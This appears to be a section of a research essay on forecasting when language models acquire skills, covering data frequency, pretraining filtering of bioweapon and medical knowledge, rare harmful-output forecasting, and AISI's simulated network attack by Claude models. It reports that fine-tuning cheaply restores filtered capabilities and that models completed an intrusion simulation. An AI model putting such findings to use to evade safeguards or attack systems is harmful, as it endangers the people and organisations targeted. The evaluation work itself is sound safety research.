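Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, trained 163-million-parameter language models to name the larger of two countries. They mixed natural text with artificial sentences stating the right answer, and varied the share p of these sentences while keeping the total at 1.1 billion tokens. The last column of the table is calculated from the rule that learning time is proportional to 1/p, calibrated on the 0.1% run.

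| Share of task data | When the model started comparing areas | Prediction of the 1/p rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Within 1,000 steps | Step 250 |
| 0.1% | About step 2,500 | Used for calibration |
| 0.01% | Never | Step 25,000 |
| 0% | Never | Never |

The predicted order is right, and the 1% run is consistent with the rule. Chan and colleagues attribute the failure at 0.01% to a critical density of task data, below which learning the task reduces the loss too little to displace simpler shortcuts. The 0.01% run may also have been too short for such a rare skill to appear.

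The shortcuts also affect the forecast. The models first learned to name whichever country the text had mentioned more often, which works fairly well because large countries get more mentions. With 0.1% task data, they then favoured one position in the question for a while before they learned to compare areas. When the researchers made all countries about equally common in the text, the models learned the correct comparison earlier with the same amount of task data. The share of examples that use a skill therefore did not by itself determine when the models learned it.

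OLMo-2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, trained only on natural text, went through the phases in the same order, though some phases were missing for some tasks and model sizes. This supports the order of learning at a larger scale but doesn't test the 1/p rule, because nobody controlled how often the skill appeared in that text.

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, used a skill in every training example and still found large differences in how long it took to learn. Their network receives T tokens, each a list of d random numbers, and the correct output depends on only one of them. The network must learn which token to attend to and what to do with it. Attention starts out evenly spread, so the relevant token has little influence and the network is slow to learn what to do with it. Until it has learned some of this, training does not shift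 its attention toward that token. Progress on either part then speeds up the other, as with the two weights of a skill in the multilinear model.

The resulting plateau's length is roughly proportional to T√d/B, where B is the number of times the relevant token appears in the input. In a standard two-layer transformer trained with Adam, the plateau instead grew as d^1.29 · (T/B)^0.80. Zucchet and colleagues also trained transformers to look up a value in a list of pairs. According to their fitted power law, doubling the number of pairs makes the plateau 4.8 times as long.

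Repetition within an input made learning the lookup task about 4 times faster, and showing a few items more often across inputs made it about twice as fast. Too much repetition made the networks adopt strategies that failed on unrepeated data.

These results matter for the recipe's threshold. If a target skill requires searching twice as many pairs as the reference skill, the threshold could be nearly five times higher, which would delay the invented target by almost two years. Ten uses in one document may also teach more than ten uses in separate documents, so a simple count of uses can be misleading.

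In ordinary text, the link between how often a skill is used and when a model learns it can disappear. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* tested 1,270 criteria for judging text and found no correlation between when models learned to recognise a criterion and how often the words in its name occur in the training data. Models were late to learn some criteria with common names, such as "active voice", though these word counts only roughly measure how often a concept is used.

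The evidence is older and clearer for facts. Chan and colleagues cite two 2023 studies, by Kandpal and colleagues and by Allen-Zhu and Li, as showing that models of this size can't reliably learn rare facts from natural text. But facts are easier to count than abilities such as breaking into a network, so we can infer little about those abilities from these studies.

### What happens when the data is removed?

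Developers sometimes filter pretraining text to keep a model from learning something. Filtering makes the skills that the removed text teaches rarer in the training data, so the model should learn them later or not at all.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, applied this to knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models on 550 billion tokens each. The stronger of their two filters discarded every document with at least two blocklisted terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. Models given filtered data were trained on some of the remaining text twice to keep the number of tokens equal across all models.

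The researchers tested the models with a public multiple-choice exam used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Because choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the exam, they removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also used a version that never shows the model the options together and instead compares the probability it assigns to each. On that version, the filtered models scored about as well as chance, while their general knowledge showed no apparent decline.

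This is what the frequency account predicts. But the filter removed nearly all the relevant text, and the experiment used a single model size, so the result can't show how much later a skill would appear if it were ten times rarer.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, come closer to measuring a delay. They removed medical text, as a harmless substitute for dangerous text, from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. One method dropped whole documents and another hid single tokens. They compared each filtered model's loss on medical articles with the losses of unfiltered models to calculate how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. For the largest model, it would need about 30 times less compute than with document filtering and over 7,000 times less than with token filtering.

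Under the recipe with α = 0.083, a skill that is r times rarer needs about r^1.92 times the compute. A slowdown of 7,000 therefore corresponds to a 100-fold cut in frequency, and a slowdown of 30 to a sixfold cut. The token classifier scored 0.894 on a measure that combines the share of medical tokens it finds with the share of its labels that are right. If both shares were about 0.89, the classifier missed about one medical token in nine. For a ninefold cut in frequency, the recipe would predict a slowdown of only about 70.

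The gap may exist partly because the tokens the classifier missed were borderline cases that teach little medicine. The figure of 7,000 is also uncertain. Rathi and Radford say their models cover two orders of magnitude in compute, so they presumably had to extrapolate the line for the unfiltered models well below the smallest model.

A harder problem for the recipe is that the slowdown grew with model size. If a filter makes every medical skill rarer by the same factor, the compute needed should rise by a constant factor. Perhaps what small models learn from medical articles is mostly general language that also appears in the remaining text, while larger models learn specialised knowledge that appears only in the removed text. The filter would then effectively cut the frequency of rarer skills by a larger factor.

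The same trend appears in protein models. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. In one test, they measured how well the models ranked the effects of mutations, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect ranking. On viral proteins, the correlation rose by 0.196 from the smallest model to the largest without filtering, but by only 0.071 with filtering. On other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 with or without filtering.

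The filtered models thus still made about a third of the improvement on viral proteins without training on any protein labelled as viral. Some of the information a model needs about these proteins must appear elsewhere in the training data, so counting only the viral proteins would underestimate how often the model could practise the relevant skills. Similarly, Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from short fragments in English documents.

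According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering training data seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours, and researchers do not yet fully understand how training data relates to emergent capabilities. A narrow behaviour may draw on skills that occur throughout the text, which would leave no particular set of documents to remove or count.

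### Forecasting rare outputs of a finished model

A model can already have an ability but show it very rarely. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast how often a finished model will produce unwanted outputs when it receives far more queries than its developer tested. They study behaviours that few queries trigger, whereas the recipe concerns skills that are rarely used in the training text.

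One forecasting method measures each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled answer to that query shows the behaviour being forecast. It then tracks how the highest probability grows as the number of queries n increases. For large n, it assumes that the negative logarithm of the highest probability falls as a power of n, based on extreme value theory.

Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one in 10,000. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 13.8 and 9.2, so a tenfold increase in queries reduces the logarithm by a third. If that pattern continues, two more tenfold increases reduce it to 4.1, so the riskiest query in 100,000 should trigger the behaviour 1.7% of the time. A developer could calculate this after testing only 1,000 queries without seeing a bad answer.

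Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, with up to 100,000 generated queries about making dangerous substances. In most tests, they measured the probability that a model would produce one specific harmful text or keyword. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all settings, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the queries, underestimated the risk 72% of the time.

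The forecasts reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, and they assume that later queries resemble the tested ones. People trying to misuse a model may change their queries when their first attempts fail.

Researchers can check such a forecast by sending more queries to the same model, but to check the recipe they must train a larger one, which costs far more. Jones and colleagues' method can't predict when the next model will acquire an ability, since further training can change all the probabilities at once.

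### A simulated network attack

Cybersecurity tests show how much warning a partial score can give. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploration to full control, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) that this Anthropic model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never completed the attack.

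Before Mythos Preview, every model scored zero on the pass/fail measure, which did not show how close any of them was to succeeding. One model's average of 16 completed steps showed that it could get halfway. Partial credit of this kind, which Schaeffer and colleagues recommend, also makes better use of a few expensive attempts, because under pass/fail scoring a model that succeeds 10% of the time will fail ten attempts in a row 35% of the time.

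The step count would still have been a poor guide to when a model would finish. Mythos Preview's ten attempts covered about 220 steps in total, 96 of them in the three attempts that finished. The other seven averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. Most of the rise in the average came from the three attempts that got past the points where the others stopped.

Predicting a pass rate from the average number of steps completed requires knowing how difficult each step is. If all steps were equally hard and an attempt ended at its first failure, a model that averages 16 steps would finish 22% of the time, and one that averages 22 steps would finish 46% of the time. The actual rates were zero and 30%. Ten attempts is a small sample, but the results are consistent with a few hard steps stopping most attempts. If so, a model might stay at the same average for a long time, or it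 might gain the missing skill and complete nearly all the remaining steps.

Scoring partial progress on a task also requires a list of its steps. Zucchet and colleagues note that researchers can typically construct measures of hidden progress only after an ability has appeared. AISI avoided this problem because human attackers already know the steps, but no such list would exist for an attack that nobody has carried out.

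*What do Language Models Learn and When?* suggests another form of monitoring. Models learn many simple tasks in a similar order, so developers could use a set of these tasks to check whether a training run is ahead of schedule. But the schedule is based on skills that earlier models have learned, so it doesn't show when a new skill will appear.

The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for triggering alarms. AISI therefore says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. For the same reason, forecasting when a model will complete the simulation does not establish when it could do the same damage to a real company.

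### Extrapolating the length of tasks

AISI also extrapolates a trend that requires no knowledge of skills or their frequencies. It estimates how long a human expert would take on each of a set of cybersecurity tasks, then calculates a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that the estimated doubling time of this horizon was 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin.

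Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, reaching 8 hours from there would take 23 months. AISI fitted the trend to a shorter period than that, starting in late 2024. Mythos Preview completed all six tasks of 8 hours or more on every attempt.

AISI cannot measure the newest models precisely because they solve nearly all its longest tasks. It does not know whether the two models are an exception or the start of a faster trend. Leaving out any single earlier model moved the 4.7-month estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, but this check can't reveal a future change of pace. AISI describes the fitted curve as neither a prediction nor a fixed law.

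Other measurements give similar rates of growth. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports an estimate by Lyptus Research that time horizons on offensive cyber tasks have doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. The study used a 50% success rate and tested ten human experts. This agreement supports the direction and rough speed of the trend, but a time horizon averages over many tasks, so it can't be used to predict when any particular ability will arrive.

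### Training, tools and reasoning after pretraining

The recipe counts uses of a skill in the pretraining text, but developers now also train models in other ways after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training makes the outputs that earned high scores more likely. The developer chooses the tasks, so a skill that is very rare in text can be common in this phase.

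The hypothetical target skill needs 100,000 uses, and pretraining on 10^12 tokens would supply 10,000 of them. If later training supplied the other 90,000, and each counted as much as a use in the pretraining text, the skill would appear about 2.75 years earlier than forecast.

Pretraining would still matter, because reinforcement learning can only reward successes that occur. In a million attempts, a model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries would succeed about 1,000 times, while one that succeeds once in a billion would probably never succeed. The skill's frequency in the pretraining text may therefore affect whether reinforcement learning can start to improve it, without determining when the skill becomes reliable.

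Fine-tuning, which continues training on a narrower set of examples, can quickly restore performance lost by filtering the pretraining data. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered protein models on the proteins they had removed, using at most 1.3 billion tokens, 0.4% of the number used in pretraining. This restored almost all the lost performance and cost up to 79 dollars for the largest model. The filtered language models of O'Brien and colleagues were more resistant, through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant text.

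Ordinary post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, may change less. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, it raised scores by 0.03 to 0.04 on criteria that models had learned or were still learning, but by only 0.008 on criteria where larger models had stopped improving. These results may not apply to long tasks, since carrying one out is very different from recognising a criterion in a text.

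Fine-tuning could also become a forecasting method. Zucchet and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Snell and colleagues, who found that for some tasks, the performance of fine-tuned models can predict whether larger models will develop the ability to do them. This method requires examples of the task but no estimate of how often the task appears in the training text.

Tools can supply knowledge that training did not. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that are easy to answer with the abstract of a scientific paper at hand. Their models trained on filtered data did well when they could read the abstract, so keeping the text out of pretraining did not stop them from using it later. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can give a model the right documents could also read them directly, which limits how much the model adds.

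Letting a model reason for longer also changes what it can do, without changing its weights. In AISI's network attack, models kept completing more steps as the token budget rose towards 100 million. On the shorter tasks, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens to keep the results comparable. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest of these on every attempt under this limit, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed it. A forecast of when a model will have an ability therefore has to state how much computation the user can use on each attempt.
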